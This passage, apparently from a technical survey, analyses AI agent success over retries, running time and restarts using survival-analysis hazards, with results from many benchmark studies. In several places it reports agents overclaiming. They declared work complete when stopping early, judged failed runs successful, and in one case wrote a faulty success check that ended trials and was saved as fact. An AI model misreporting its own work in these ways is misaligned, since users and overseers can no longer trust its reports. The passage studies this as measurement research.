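The second factor approaches 1 as n grows, but the first doesn't change, so the success rate cannot exceed a/(a + w). Suppose a check passes every correct solution and 5% of the wrong ones. On a task with p = 50%, the ceiling is 95%. It drops to 51% if p is 5%, and to 9% if p is 0.5%. A check that works well on the first attempt may therefore be nearly useless on the hard tasks left after many retries.

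Stronger models make fewer mistakes, but tests written in advance seem to catch a smaller share of them. On a set of programming problems, Iyengar found that the original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong solutions written by Vicuna-7B, an old and weak model, and 31% of those written by GPT-4o.

Asking several judges doesn't always help, because they tend to make the same mistakes. On a set of mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. Using nine judgements instead of one barely changed the success rate on those problems, but raised it by up to 4.8 points on a set of science questions.

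Suvarna and colleagues tested how well models recognise a successful run on the command-line tasks. Choosing at random from 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B would yield a correct one 42% of the time, and choosing perfectly would yield one 85% of the time. GLM-5.2 chose a correct attempt 65% of the time, and Qwen3.5-9B did so 54% of the time. On one task from the harder set, Qwen3.5-9B succeeded once in 32 attempts but judged 31 of them successful.

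Checks can also reject correct work or give inconsistent results. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the issues in SWE-bench Lite had tests that sometimes passed and sometimes failed the same solution. With enough attempts at such an issue, an agent may pass by luck, which may explain some of the growth in pass@n on software tasks. However, Brown and colleagues got similar results after removing these issues.

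### What later attempts cost

Even with a reliable check, each additional completion costs more than the last. Huang (2026), in *The Retry Tax*, calculated this cost for an agent built with the OpenHands software and GPT-5, using four recorded runs on each of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The agent retries each task until it passes the benchmark's tests or reaches a limit on attempts. Huang averaged over every possible order of the recorded runs. The hazards in the table follow from the completion rates.

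| Limit on attempts | Tasks completed | Completion hazard on the last attempt | Cost per completion | Cost per added completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.7% | 60% | $0.70 | $0.70 |
| 2 | 66.1% | 16% | $0.92 | $3.02 |
| 3 | 68.5% | 7% | $1.13 | $6.96 |
| 4 | 70.0% | 5% | $1.32 | $10.14 |

An agent with a 59.7% chance of success on every attempt at every task would have completed 97% of the tasks within four attempts, at a constant average cost of $0.70 per completion. In the recorded runs, that average nearly doubled. Almost all of the increase comes from the falling hazard, because later attempts cost only slightly more to run, at about $0.48 compared with $0.42 for the first. A fourth attempt costs $0.48 and succeeds about one time in 21, so each completion it adds costs roughly $10.

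Huang proved that this happens for any mixture of tasks if every attempt costs the same, attempts are independent and each task's p stays fixed. Allowing retries then can't lower the average cost per completion, and it leaves that cost unchanged only if all tasks are equally hard.

For example, suppose that half of the tasks have a p of 90% and half have a p of 10%. One attempt at each task completes half of them, which is an average of two attempts per completion. Retrying each failure once raises the share completed to 59% and the average to 2.5 attempts per completion, because nine tenths of the failures are tasks with a p of 10%. The retries alone take 5.6 attempts per additional completion. If every task had a p of 50%, retrying each failure once would raise the share completed to 75%, still at two attempts per completion.

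The size of the effect depends on the tasks and the agent. Huang also used data from *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), in which 12 agents each attempted the same 500 software tasks ten times. Allowing four attempts instead of one typically raised the cost per completion by 77%. On customer-service tasks for airlines and telecoms companies, the typical increase among four agents was 24%.

The $10 figure for the fourth attempt is fairly uncertain. With four recorded runs per task, the fourth attempt can add a completion only on tasks where exactly one run succeeded, and the completion rates imply about 30 such tasks. The calculation also assumes that the user can run the benchmark's tests after every attempt, but someone with a new software issue often has no complete set of tests.

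Whether $10 is too much depends on what a completed task is worth. Under Huang's assumptions, the cost of each added completion rises with every attempt, so a user can raise the limit until the next completion would cost more than it is worth. The average cost is a poor guide to this decision. At a limit of four attempts it is only $1.32 per completion, but the fourth attempt costs $10 per completion it adds, which is too much for someone who values a completion at $5.

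The money for later attempts might also be better spent elsewhere. Meir and colleagues suggest trying every task with a small model first and sending only the unsolved ones to a larger model. Several cheap attempts can still be good value. At 2024 prices, five attempts with DeepSeek's model at every issue in SWE-bench Lite cost $10.80 in total and solved 29.6% of them, while a single attempt with Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $51 and solved 26.7%.

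## How the chance of finishing grows during one run

A user can let one attempt run longer instead of starting more attempts. The chance of success then depends on how long the agent runs, which researchers measure in hours, tokens or model calls (requests to the model, each usually followed by one action).

### Completion curves over running time

If F(t) is the probability that a run has finished correctly by time t, the Weibull completion curve is

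F(t) = 1 − exp(−(t/s)^κ)

With κ = 1 this is the exponential curve, which has a constant completion hazard. The table compares three agents that each finish half of their runs correctly within an hour.

| κ | Finished by 1 hour | By 2 hours | By 4 hours | Chance that a run unfinished at 1 hour finishes by 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 62% | 75% | 25% |
| 1 | 50% | 75% | 94% | 50% |
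| 2 | 50% | 94% | Over 99.9% | 88% |

The event here is finishing, so a κ below 1 is unfavorable: the agent's rate of finishing falls as it runs. Hamilton's κ of about 0.6 describes failures over human time, where a value below 1 is favorable, so we can't infer from it whether an agent becomes less productive as it runs.

### Runs that reach the limit

Many runs hit a limit on time or tokens before they finish. These runs are right-censored, and leaving them out makes an agent look faster than it is. Suppose ten runs have a limit of ten hours each. Six finish correctly after four hours on average, and the other four are still working at the limit, so the ten runs work for 64 hours in total. If the completion hazard is constant, its best estimate is 6/64, or 0.09 per hour, which gives a half-life of 7.4 hours. Without the four unfinished runs, the estimate would be 6/24, or 0.25 per hour,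 and the half-life would be 2.8 hours.

Treating the limit as the end of an agent's ability causes the opposite error. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models between 5 and 30 million tokens per run, 10 to 1,000 times the usual budget for the benchmarks. In one version of the test, a model could submit up to 999 answers and was told after each whether it was right. The run ended at the first correct answer. Success rates kept rising well beyond the usual budgets on FrontierMath (advanced mathematics), TerminalBench (command-line tasks) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge). Newer models usually did better at large budgets, so tests with small budgets can understate progress between generations. McFadyen and colleagues also warn that a curve may flatten only because a timeout or a cap on the number of turns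 ended the runs.

A curve traced along one long run may also differ from one built from separate runs with different budgets. METR (2026) points out that someone who expects to work for a week will choose a different strategy from someone who has a day, and an agent that knows its budget might also adjust its strategy to fit. The size of this effect in practice is unclear.

### Runs that end with a wrong answer

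An agent may also submit a wrong answer and stop. Survival analysts call this a competing risk, an event that prevents the one being studied (here, success). Extra time wouldn't help such a run, though it might have helped one that reached its time limit.

Each way of ending has its own hazard among the runs still working. Suppose that the hazard is 0.2 per hour for a correct finish and 0.1 per hour for a wrong one. Runs then end at a total rate of 0.3 per hour, and two thirds of them end correctly, so

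Pr(correct finish by t) = (0.2/0.3) × (1 − exp(−0.3t))

| Running time | Correct | Wrong | Unfinished | Predicted correct if wrong finishes count as unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 17% | 9% | 74% | 18% |
| 5 hours | 52% | 26% | 22% | 63% |
| 10 hours | 63% | 32% | 5% | 86% |
| No limit | 67% | 33% | 0% | 100% |

The last column comes from 1 − exp(−0.2t), which treats wrong finishes as censored. The formula is nearly correct at one hour, when few runs have ended, but is 11 percentage points too high at five hours. It would be correct only for an agent that never stopped at a wrong answer and still reached correct ones at a hazard of 0.2 per hour.

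In this example, success levels off at 67% although no task is impossible and the agent never becomes less productive. Among runs still working, the completion hazard stays at 0.2 per hour. But an analyst who recorded only the successes might think the hazard falls. They would divide the rate of new successes by the share of all runs that had not yet succeeded, which gives 0.2 per hour at the start, 0.09 at five hours and 0.03 at ten. This figure falls because a growing share of the runs without a success have already ended with a wrong answer.

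If the hazards of a correct finish and a wrong finish are both constant, the two take equally long on average. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) found that failed runs were longer. With the coding agent OpenHands, they had 31% more steps than successful runs on SWE-bench Lite and 83% more on SWE-bench Verified. With SWE-agent, another coding agent, they had 13% and 19% more. A correct finish could become less likely relative to a wrong one as a run goes on, or hard issues may take longer and fail more often. Any failed runs that hit a step limit would also raise the average length of failed runs.

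### Right and wrong answers over a token budget

Jiang, Fang and Yu (2026), in *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished*, estimated both hazards from 278,700 answers to competition mathematics problems from the MATH benchmark. Ten versions of open models from the Qwen and Gemma families each answered 2,787 problems ten times. Answers could be up to 4,096 tokens long, and the 3.4% that reached this limit counted as censored. The models wrote each answer in one response, with their reasoning mode off and without tools, so the results may not carry over to agents.

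Each hazard in the model depends on the problem's text and the number of tokens written so far. Unlike a Weibull hazard, it can switch between rising and falling as the token count grows. This pattern differs between AI models and between right and wrong answers.

For a problem with average features, the hazard of a correct finish rose early and then fell for all ten models. The early rise is expected because any answer takes some tokens to write, and the shortest in the data had 74. A survival model with a constant hazard can't reproduce this rise. It predicted that 16% of answers would be complete and correct within 128 tokens, but only 0.1% were. The more flexible survival model predicted 1.1%.

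The hazard of a wrong finish varied more between models. It peaked later than the hazard of a correct finish for the two Qwen2.5 models, and stayed high in long answers for the two Qwen3 models. For these four models and Gemma4-31B, it eventually exceeded the hazard of a correct finish. After that point, an unfinished answer was more likely to end wrong than right in the next few tokens. For the Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 models and Gemma4-26B, the hazard of a wrong finish stayed below that of a correct finish throughout.

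The hazard of a correct finish can fall even if a model's prospects on a given problem don't get worse as it writes. The text of a problem shows only part of its difficulty, so answers still unfinished after 2,000 tokens may come mostly from problems that are harder than they look. The repeated answers suggest that these hidden differences are large. Jiang and colleagues used the predicted success rate on each problem to calculate the chance of at least one correct answer in ten within 512 tokens. The average was 90%, but the actual figure was 51%. Differences in difficulty between similar-looking problems would produce such a gap, though errors in the predicted success rates could account for some of it.

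The models also failed in different ways, as these results on 1,387 problems kept aside for testing show.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Unfinished at 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.2% | 25.1% | 0.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 87.3% | 11.7% | 0.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.2% | 2.1% | 9.7% |
| Gemma4-31B | 97.3% | 2.4% | 0.3% |

Qwen3-14B and Qwen3.5-9B had nearly the same success rate, but a higher token limit could help Qwen3.5-9B much more. If every unfinished answer turned out to be correct, Qwen3.5-9B would gain almost ten percentage points and Qwen3-14B less than one.

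The fitted curves matched the average over all problems better than the results for easy or hard problems. When Jiang and colleagues compared predictions with results by difficulty for two Gemma models, correct answers at first accumulated earlier than predicted on the easiest problems (Level 1) and later than predicted on the hardest (Level 5). At the full 4,096 tokens, the predicted share of correct answers across the ten models was about right, but the predictions included too few wrong answers and too many unfinished ones.

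### When coding agents reach a solution

Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, measured completion times for a tool-using coding agent on SWE-bench Verified issues from SymPy, a mathematics library. After each of the agent's actions, they ran hidden tests on a copy of its code and recorded the first version that passed. This shows when the agent first reached a solution, even if it later broke the code again.

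They ran the agent with two models on the same seven issues, five times per issue, with a limit of 30 calls.

| Model | Solved by call 16 | Still working after call 16 | Solved in calls 17 to 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29 of 35 | 6 | 0 of 6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 8 of 35 | 27 | 16 of 27 |

Luna's completion hazard dropped to zero after call 16, while DeepSeek's rose. DeepSeek solved the issue in 23% of its runs within the first 16 calls, and in 59% of the remaining runs within the next 14. So whether the hazard rises or falls can depend on the model as well as the tasks. Luna's drop probably reflects the mix of issues, since five of its six remaining runs were on an issue it never solved.

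Jain and Vedam then tested whether a higher limit would bring late successes. They chose four harder issues that Luna had failed in all five earlier runs, and allowed up to 60 calls in each of 20 new runs. Only one run succeeded, at call 17. Seventeen runs ended because the model produced three invalid tool commands in a row, 14 of them after call 30. These breakdowns are a competing risk, as wrong answers are, and the extra calls mostly gave them more time to happen. With only 20 runs on four issues, though, the results don't rule out occasional late successes.

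### Stalls and unused time

Some tasks, such as making a program run faster, have no single correct finish, so an agent can keep improving its score. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies two benchmarks of such tasks. AutoLab has 36 research-engineering tasks with budgets of 2 to 12 hours, and FrontierSWE has 34 software tasks with a limit of 20 hours. The data include 665 AutoLab runs by seven models and 1,517 public FrontierSWE runs by nine models. Of the FrontierSWE runs, 724 had a complete record of scores.

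The event in their analysis is a new best score, which can happen many times in one run. A stall is the time since the last new best score. To separate the effect of stalls from that of task difficulty, they compared runs by the same model on the same task after the same amount of time. Each doubling of the stall multiplied the odds of a new best score in the next 2.5% of the budget by 0.92 on AutoLab and 0.74 on FrontierSWE. The AutoLab effect could be due to chance, although it was clearer on the 31 tasks with more complete scoring.

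On FrontierSWE, a stall 16 times as long cuts the odds of another improvement by about 70%. But the length of a stall didn't predict the size of the next improvement, which depended on how far the run was behind other runs by the same model. A run that was 10 points (out of 100) behind made improvements 6.5 points larger on AutoLab and 8.7 points larger on FrontierSWE. A long stall is therefore a weak reason to give up on a run with a low score, and whether to restart it also depends on how much useful work would be lost.

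Agents often stopped long before their time ran out. On AutoLab, agents ended 66% of runs themselves, typically after using 32% of the budget. On FrontierSWE, 77% of runs ended before the limit. Agents tended to stop just after submitting work, whether or not it had improved their score. In 87% of the AutoLab runs that agents ended themselves, they claimed in their final message that the work was complete. Agents checked the clock in only 10% of all AutoLab runs.

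To estimate how much agents that stopped early would have gained by continuing, Zheng and colleagues looked at runs by the same model on the same task that had a similar score when the agent stopped but kept going. By the deadline, these runs had gained another 4.8 points on AutoLab and 7.2 on FrontierSWE. No one made the stopped agents continue, however, and the runs that kept going may have had better prospects. A third benchmark, EdgeBench, doesn't let agents stop early. Of the gains each model made there between hours 2 and 12, 31% to 43% came after hour 6. Those last six hours were 60% of the period, so progress had slowed but not stopped.

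Early stopping also affects how models compare. The table shows the points that five of the AutoLab models gained after the first 5% of the budget, divided by either the time available or the time they worked.

| Model | Median share of budget used | Points per budget available | Points per budget worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 100% | 51 | 60 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 95% | 52 | 65 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 64% | 46 | 79 |
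| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21% | 42 | 123 |
| GPT-5.5 | 21% | 32 | 119 |

Stopping early raises a model's rate in the last column because progress is fastest at the start. But during a period when most runs of every model had not yet stopped, Gemini still had the highest rate of the seven models and GPT-5.5 had the third highest.

The average AutoLab score rose much more slowly late in the budget than early on. Zheng and colleagues attributed 28% of this slowdown to runs that had ended, and the rest to slower progress in runs that continued.

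### Weibull fits to completion times

No published study appears to have fitted a Weibull curve to the times at which AI agents finish tasks correctly. The Weibull fits that Zhao re-examined relate success to human time and don't use the agent's running time. Jiang and colleagues used a more flexible curve, Jain and Vedam worked directly from the recorded completion times, and Zheng and colleagues studied new best scores.

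A plain Weibull curve would probably fit poorly. It can't describe a hazard that rises and then falls, as all ten models' did in the MATH data, and it always reaches 100% eventually. An analyst could multiply it by a ceiling q to allow for wrong finishes and impossible tasks:

F(t) = q × (1 − exp(−(t/s)^κ))

But a low ceiling and a low κ are hard to tell apart in short runs. A curve with κ = 0.5 and no ceiling can give success rates of 50% at one hour and 62% at two hours, and so can a constant hazard with a ceiling of 67%. By four hours, the first curve reaches 75% and the second 66%.

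Many benchmarks don't publish the data that such a fit would need. *DeltaML-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on machine-learning research code, gives only average running times. One Claude agent with a 12-hour limit stopped after 0.8 hours on average and had a success rate of 19.8%, but we can't tell from the average whether its short runs solved the task quickly or gave up early. *DecompGym* (2026), in which agents design algorithms, reports how many problems were solved within each amount of running time. However, it adds up the time over as many as ten attempts and pools all the problems, so a falling hazard could again come from the mix of easy and hard ones. Checking whether the hazard also falls on individual tasks would require several runs at each task, with the time and outcome of every run.

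## Starting again or carrying on with what was learned

An agent that starts again loses its notes, its half-finished code and its knowledge of what has already failed. A stateful run is a run, or a series of runs, that keeps these things, along with the agent's mistakes. Its completion hazard can rise as the agent learns, which never happens with independent attempts at the same task.

### Guessing a code

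A lock with ten possible codes is a simple example. Someone who forgets every guess and picks at random has a completion hazard of 1/10 on each guess. Their chance of opening the lock within ten guesses is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%, and they need ten guesses on average.

Someone who remembers the wrong codes chooses among ten, then nine, then eight. The hazard on guess n is 1/(11 − n), which rises from 10% on the first guess to 100% on the tenth. The right code is equally likely to come up on any of the ten guesses, so finding it takes 5.5 guesses on average.

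| Guess | Hazard, guesses forgotten | Opened so far | Hazard, wrong codes ruled out | Opened so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 10% | 19% | 11% | 20% |
| 5 | 10% | 41% | 17% | 50% |
| 9 | 10% | 61% | 50% | 90% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% | 100% | 100% |

In *What Structurally Breaks an Agent?*, Anand, Wang and Du (2026) ran a longer version of this game with simple programs instead of language models. Each task had eight steps, and each step had four or eight possible codes. With eight wrong guesses allowed per task, random guessing completed 1.27% of tasks, and ruling out failed codes completed 6.54%. With 56 allowed, the figures were 79% and 100%. A program that rules out failed codes can't exceed 56 wrong guesses, because it makes at most seven at each of the eight steps.

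Memory helps here only because the right code stays the same and the program learns when a guess was wrong. In another version, one wrong guess ended the task, and the program could work out every code from values it saw at the start. A program that tracked these values without error completed every task. When Anand and colleagues changed the values at random after each step without showing the new ones, the same program completed none.

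### When a restart pays

Suppose a run has worked for t hours without finishing, r hours of the budget remain, and F(t) is the completion curve for this task. A share 1 − F(t) of runs are unfinished at time t, and a share F(t + r) − F(t) finish during the next r hours. If no run stops early at a wrong answer, the two options have these chances of success:

carrying on: [F(t + r) − F(t)]/[1 − F(t)]

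starting again: F(r)

Suppose a run is unfinished after t hours and the user has r hours left. If H is the cumulative hazard of completion, the chance of finishing in the time left is 1 − exp(−[H(t + r) − H(t)]) for carrying on and 1 − exp(−H(r)) for starting again. Restarting gives the better chance if a run accumulates more hazard in its first r hours than in the r hours after time t. This is true when the hazard falls over time, while carrying on is better when it rises and the two chances are equal when it is constant.

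The table applies this to a four-hour budget and Weibull completion curves with a scale of four hours. The last two columns are for a run still unfinished after one hour.

| κ | One four-hour run | Four fresh one-hour runs | Carry on for three more hours | Start a fresh three-hour run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 63% | 82% | 43% | 57% |
| 1 | 63% | 63% | 53% | 53% |
| 2 | 63% | 22% | 61% | 43% |

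The Weibull curve behind the first row is unrealistic for very short runs. When κ is below 1, its hazard is infinite at the start, whereas a real agent first has to read the task. The curve therefore implies that even shorter runs would be better, and with κ = 0.6, 240 one-minute runs would succeed more than 99.9% of the time. If every run needs 15 minutes before it can make progress, four one-hour runs succeed 77% of the time and sixteen quarter-hour runs never succeed.

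The same formula gives the best length for each run. If a budget B allows B/c runs of length c, their total cumulative hazard is B × H(c)/c, so the best c is the one that maximizes the average hazard, H(c)/c. This average rises while the current hazard is above it. So if an agent's hazard first rises and then falls, the best time to restart is when the hazard has dropped to its average over the run so far.

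### The hazard must be that of the task at hand

The restart rule is misleading if F(t) comes from a mixture of easy and hard tasks. Suppose each task has a constant completion hazard, 2 per hour for half the tasks and 0.1 per hour for the rest. Across all tasks, 48% of runs finish in the first hour, but only 20% of the remaining runs finish in the second.

After an hour, a fresh run at the same unfinished task has the same 20% chance of success as carrying on, because 87% of the tasks still unfinished by then are hard ones. The pooled curve's 48% for starting again applies to a different, randomly chosen task. A user who put the pooled curve into the rule would compare 20% with 48% and restart, even though restarting doesn't improve the odds. The pooled decline is only a reason to move on to another task, as in the reset-and-discard policy of Meir and colleagues.

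By the time a user has enough timed runs to estimate the hazard for one task, they have often already solved it. In practice, they have to estimate the hazard from similar tasks and allow for how much those tasks differ.

### No cutoff suits every agent

No restart rule can be safe without some knowledge of completion times. In October 2026, Jain and Vedam proved that, for any fixed cutoff shorter than the budget, an uninterrupted run is better under some distribution of completion times. If the budget also allows at least two runs of the cutoff length, restarting is better under another distribution.

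Suppose the budget is 30 model calls and the user restarts every ten calls. If every run would finish at call 11, an uninterrupted run always succeeds and the restarted ones never do. But if a run has a 30% chance of finishing at call ten and otherwise never finishes, at least one of three short runs succeeds 66% of the time, while one long run succeeds only 30% of the time. An unfinished run can look the same at call ten in both cases, so the user can't tell whether to restart just from the lack of a solution.

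Jain and Vedam's runs on seven software issues came close to both cases, since GPT-5.6 Luna's successes came early and many of DeepSeek V4 Flash's came late. They calculated from the records of these runs that restarting at call 16, with a total of 30 calls, would raise Luna's success rate from 82.9% to 85.1% and lower DeepSeek's from 68.6% to 26.3%.

Even Luna's small gain came from one unfinished run, on an issue that Luna had solved in its four other runs. The cutoff didn't help on twelve further issues. Luna solved seven of them in every run with or without the cutoff, and on the other five the cutoff lowered the success rate from 4% to zero.

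Computer scientists have studied restarts since the 1990s, mainly for search algorithms that make random choices. Restarts help most when an algorithm's running time has a heavy tail, so that a long wait often means an unlucky start. One well-known schedule mixes many short runs with a few long ones, and its average running time is never far worse than that of the best fixed cutoff. But this guarantee assumes an unlimited search, and a user's budget is finite. Versions of this schedule achieved 46% to 67% with Luna, but zero with DeepSeek because no run was long enough for it to finish.

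Predicting which runs will fail doesn't settle the matter either. Suppose half of an agent's runs would succeed if left alone. A monitor flags 90% of the runs that would fail and 10% of those that would succeed, and the user restarts every flagged run. If a fresh run has probability p of succeeding in the time left, the overall success rate changes by

0.45p − 0.05(1 − p) = 0.5p − 0.05

The monitor is right 90% of the time whatever the chance, p, that a fresh attempt succeeds. But restarting lowers the success rate by five percentage points if p is zero and raises it by 35 if p is 80%. Failing runs are often on hard tasks, where p is low, so the most accurate alarms may come when restarting is least useful.

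### Independent samples against a tool-using agent

*When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning* (Dong and Shigida, 2026) compared three ways to spend up to $2 on each of 216 problems from the programming-contest site Codeforces. The simplest was to ask a model repeatedly for a complete solution, with no memory of earlier ones. The second was a single run of SWE-agent, in which the model could write, run and debug code in a terminal. The third split the money equally among three separate SWE-agent runs.

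Independent samples solved more problems than either use of the agent, at every budget and difficulty level and for every model tested. They also did better with the same number of model calls, so the higher cost of an agent's calls doesn't fully explain the result.

To compare methods with different prices, Dong and Shigida derive a simple measure. If one attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, a budget C pays for C/c attempts, and the chance that all of them fail is

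(1 − p)^(C/c) = exp(−C × [−ln(1 − p)/c])

The best method for a large budget is therefore the one with the highest −ln(1 − p)/c, a completion hazard per dollar. For example, a sample that costs 5 cents and succeeds 10% of the time scores 2.1, while an agent run that costs 60 cents and succeeds 60% of the time scores 1.5. With $1.20, at least one of 24 samples succeeds 92% of the time, and at least one of two agent runs succeeds 84% of the time. If cost is proportional to running time, the measure is the average hazard H(c)/c, so maximizing it also gives the best cutoff for a single method.

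Dong and Shigida ran enough attempts on one easy problem to estimate the measure directly. Claude Sonnet 4 solved the problem in just under 30% of single samples. The agent scored lower on the measure than independent samples did, partly because its cost grew almost in proportion to the square of the number of calls. Each call included the growing history of the run, and the discount for repeated text didn't cancel the effect.

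The agent's failures also suggest that its memory was of limited use. In GPT-4.1's classification of problems in the unsuccessful runs, agents cycled through similar wrong strategies in 7.4% of cases and debugged ineffectively in 7.0%. The most common problem, at 19.3%, was an algorithm that was too slow. A fresh sample might start from a better idea, which an agent that keeps improving a slow algorithm may never find.

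These results come from 2025 models and one agent framework. Contest problems also suit independent samples unusually well, because each problem fits in one prompt and the site's judge can check every sample. A single response has little chance of fixing a bug in a large codebase that the model hasn't seen. If p is close to zero, so is −ln(1 − p)/c, and no realistic number of samples makes up for that.

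### One long run or several short ones

The same choice arises between agent runs of different lengths. In RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems published in 2024, agents and human experts had budgets of several hours. Zheng and colleagues note that the best number of independent attempts depended on the agent. Recent agents are far stronger, but the best number still varies between them.

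*Infrathon* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 on six tasks in speeding up the software used to train and run AI models. It compared one run of 12 or 24 hours with the best of two or four shorter runs that together used the same total GPU time. On average, the best of four short runs reached 102.6% of the long run's score for single computations, 96.9% for larger components and 77.3% for complete systems.

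The long run did better in nine of the twelve comparisons. Astra did better with the long run on all six tasks, while Claude did better with short runs on three. These percentages are rough because there were only two tasks of each size. The pattern is plausible, though, because an engineer who changes one part of a complete system often creates a new bottleneck elsewhere, and several short runs would each have to deal with the same early bottlenecks again.

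Results on robot control suggest a more general explanation, that starting again helps when each session is long enough for a model to reach a first success. In *SEAR*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) had language models write and revise control programs for simulated robots, and compared one long session with the best of three sessions, each a third as long. On the hardest set of tasks, the short sessions lasted 40 minutes. GPT-5.6-sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash typically had their first success after 21 and 36 minutes, and did slightly better with three short sessions, by 1.6 and 2.8 percentage points. The other three models needed about an hour or more for a first success, and did 5 to 24 points worse with three short sessions.

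Part of that loss came from sessions that ended before the model had produced any program. Kimi K3 submitted one in 68% of its two-hour sessions but in only 10% of its 40-minute ones. The completion hazard is close to zero until the agent understands the task and has a first working version, and each restart repeats this period. Its length depends on both the model and the task, so a model's general ability or a task's difficulty alone is not enough to choose a session length.

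*Stateless Language Agents* (2026) cites a study of coding-agent sessions of up to 100 million tokens, in which agents improved faster than independent sampling at first and more slowly later. Splitting the budget into several shorter sessions can then work better than one very long session, as one would expect for a hazard that rises and then falls.

The restart rule doesn't apply directly when an agent gradually improves a score. Zheng and colleagues tested restarts on their AutoLab and FrontierSWE records by switching from one recorded run to another by the same model on the same task. Stopping a working run after 10% of the budget and giving the remaining time to a fresh one lowered the score by 5.8 points out of 100 on AutoLab and 5.1 on FrontierSWE. On AutoLab, even runs that had gone 30% of the budget without a new best score did 6.2 points better when continued than when restarted.

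The hazard of a new best score falls during a stall, clearly so on FrontierSWE, but a fresh run has to regain the score already reached before it can improve on it. When the agent had quit with time left, restarting added 4.4 points on AutoLab and 3.5 on FrontierSWE if the best submission from any run counted. If only the last run counted, restarting scored about eight points lower than a single run.

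A user can also combine the two approaches. Zheng and colleagues cite a method that periodically copies the best run so far and lets several agents continue from the copy. With the same amount of computing, it beat both single runs and the best of several independent runs. The agents keep the progress already made but can still try different ideas.

### Carrying experience to the next task

An agent may also learn something from one task that helps with the next. Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, gave five agents series of three to five related machine-learning tasks, with 30 minutes per task. In the stateful version, the agent kept its conversation, files and results from one task to the next, while in the reset version it started every task afresh.

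The stateful agents were far ahead early in each task, but the reset agents almost caught up. The table shows the stateful agents' average lead in the best score so far, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Share of the time used | Lead of the stateful agents |
|---|---|
| 25% | 24.0 points |
| 50% | 15.7 points |
| 75% | 6.5 points |
| 100% | 1.2 points |

Memory mostly helped agents reach a first valid solution sooner. Kimi K3 took 9.5 minutes with memory and 18.7 minutes without it. When Qin and colleagues measured only the improvement after each run's first valid solution, the stateful agents did slightly worse than the reset ones.

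Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 clearly improved in the solutions the agents finally chose, gaining 7.6 points. The other four agents' results changed by less than one point. More than half of Sonnet's average gain came from one of the nine series, in which the agent had to find the equation behind a set of data. Most comparisons used one pair of runs, so chance may explain much of this result.

Qin and colleagues also varied the time per task for GPT-5.6-Sol on one series, giving it 15, 30 or 60 minutes and repeating each comparison three times. With more time, the stateful agent's advantages in final score and in finding good solutions quickly both shrank, but its first solutions improved further relative to the reset agent's. This is probably because longer tasks gave the stateful agent more experience to draw on later, but also gave the reset agent time to discover the same things. If this holds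 more widely, memory matters most when a user has many related tasks and little time for each.

In Wang and colleagues' robot experiments, the agents kept a library of code and written notes instead of the whole conversation. Without a grasping routine saved from an earlier banana task, Kimi K3's program for putting a Rubik's cube and a banana into a bowl failed in all ten trials because the gripper's fingers landed on the banana. The program succeeded in all ten when it used the routine.

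The library raised a model's success rate by an average of 12 percentage points when its rate without the library was between 30% and 80%, compared with 3 points below that range and 0.9 above it. Weak models saved little that was useful and rarely reused it, while strong ones had little room to improve.

The library's contents mattered too. On the hardest tasks, GPT-5.6-sol succeeded 46.9% of the time without a library, 42.4% with its own and 60.6% with one written by Claude Opus 5. GPT-5.6-sol's library mostly contained instructions for locating particular objects, with settings that often didn't suit new scenes. Wang and colleagues found more general routines, such as those for grasping and for controlling the gripper, in Kimi K3's library, which raised GPT-5.6-sol's success rate to 55.7%.

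### Fixation and inherited errors

A wrong lesson can do more harm than no lesson because the agent may never test it again. In one of Wang and colleagues' experiments, Claude Opus 5 practised without an outside judge and wrote its own check for whether the robot had placed an object correctly. It tuned the check on 16 trials, only three of which were failures, and in all three the object hadn't moved. The check marked 699 later trials as successes and was wrong about 91% of them.

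The agent used this check to decide when to stop, so 637 trials ended without another attempt to grasp the object. It also saved the check's result as a fact in its notes, which carried over to every later session. The final programs succeeded 4.6% of the time, compared with 15.5% and 23.6% in two other series with the same set-up. Three independent series would have given the user a chance to notice the problem by comparing results, which a single stateful series does not allow.

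An agent can also turn one bad experience into a permanent rule. On a real robot, Claude Fable 5.1 decided that the arm could reach no further than 49 centimetres, although it could reach 56 with the gripper tilted by 15 degrees. The program failed on both test scenes that required a reach of more than 49 centimetres.

Fixation can occur even when the saved information is accurate. Qin and colleagues had agents summarise their findings on cards, with the evidence for each finding and the conditions under which it might not hold. They then gave new sessions cards from either the same series of tasks or an unrelated one. For three of the four agents, relevant cards improved the first solution by 2.6 to 5.9 points, but those agents found good solutions more slowly over the rest of the task. In one case, very specific cards kept Sonnet 4.6 working with a weaker type of forecasting model.

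Knowing what has failed may also add very little. A wrong guess at a lock with ten possible codes rules out a tenth of them, but a wrong patch for a software bug rules out only one of a vast number of possible patches. For each of four hard issues, Jain and Vedam gave Luna all its failed patches, labelled as failures, and asked for a new solution. None of the four runs succeeded. They also merged pairs of failed patches automatically, and none of the 19 combinations passed. The test of new runs was limited, because each had only 12 calls, but it suggests that an agent needs to learn why an attempt failed as well as that it failed.

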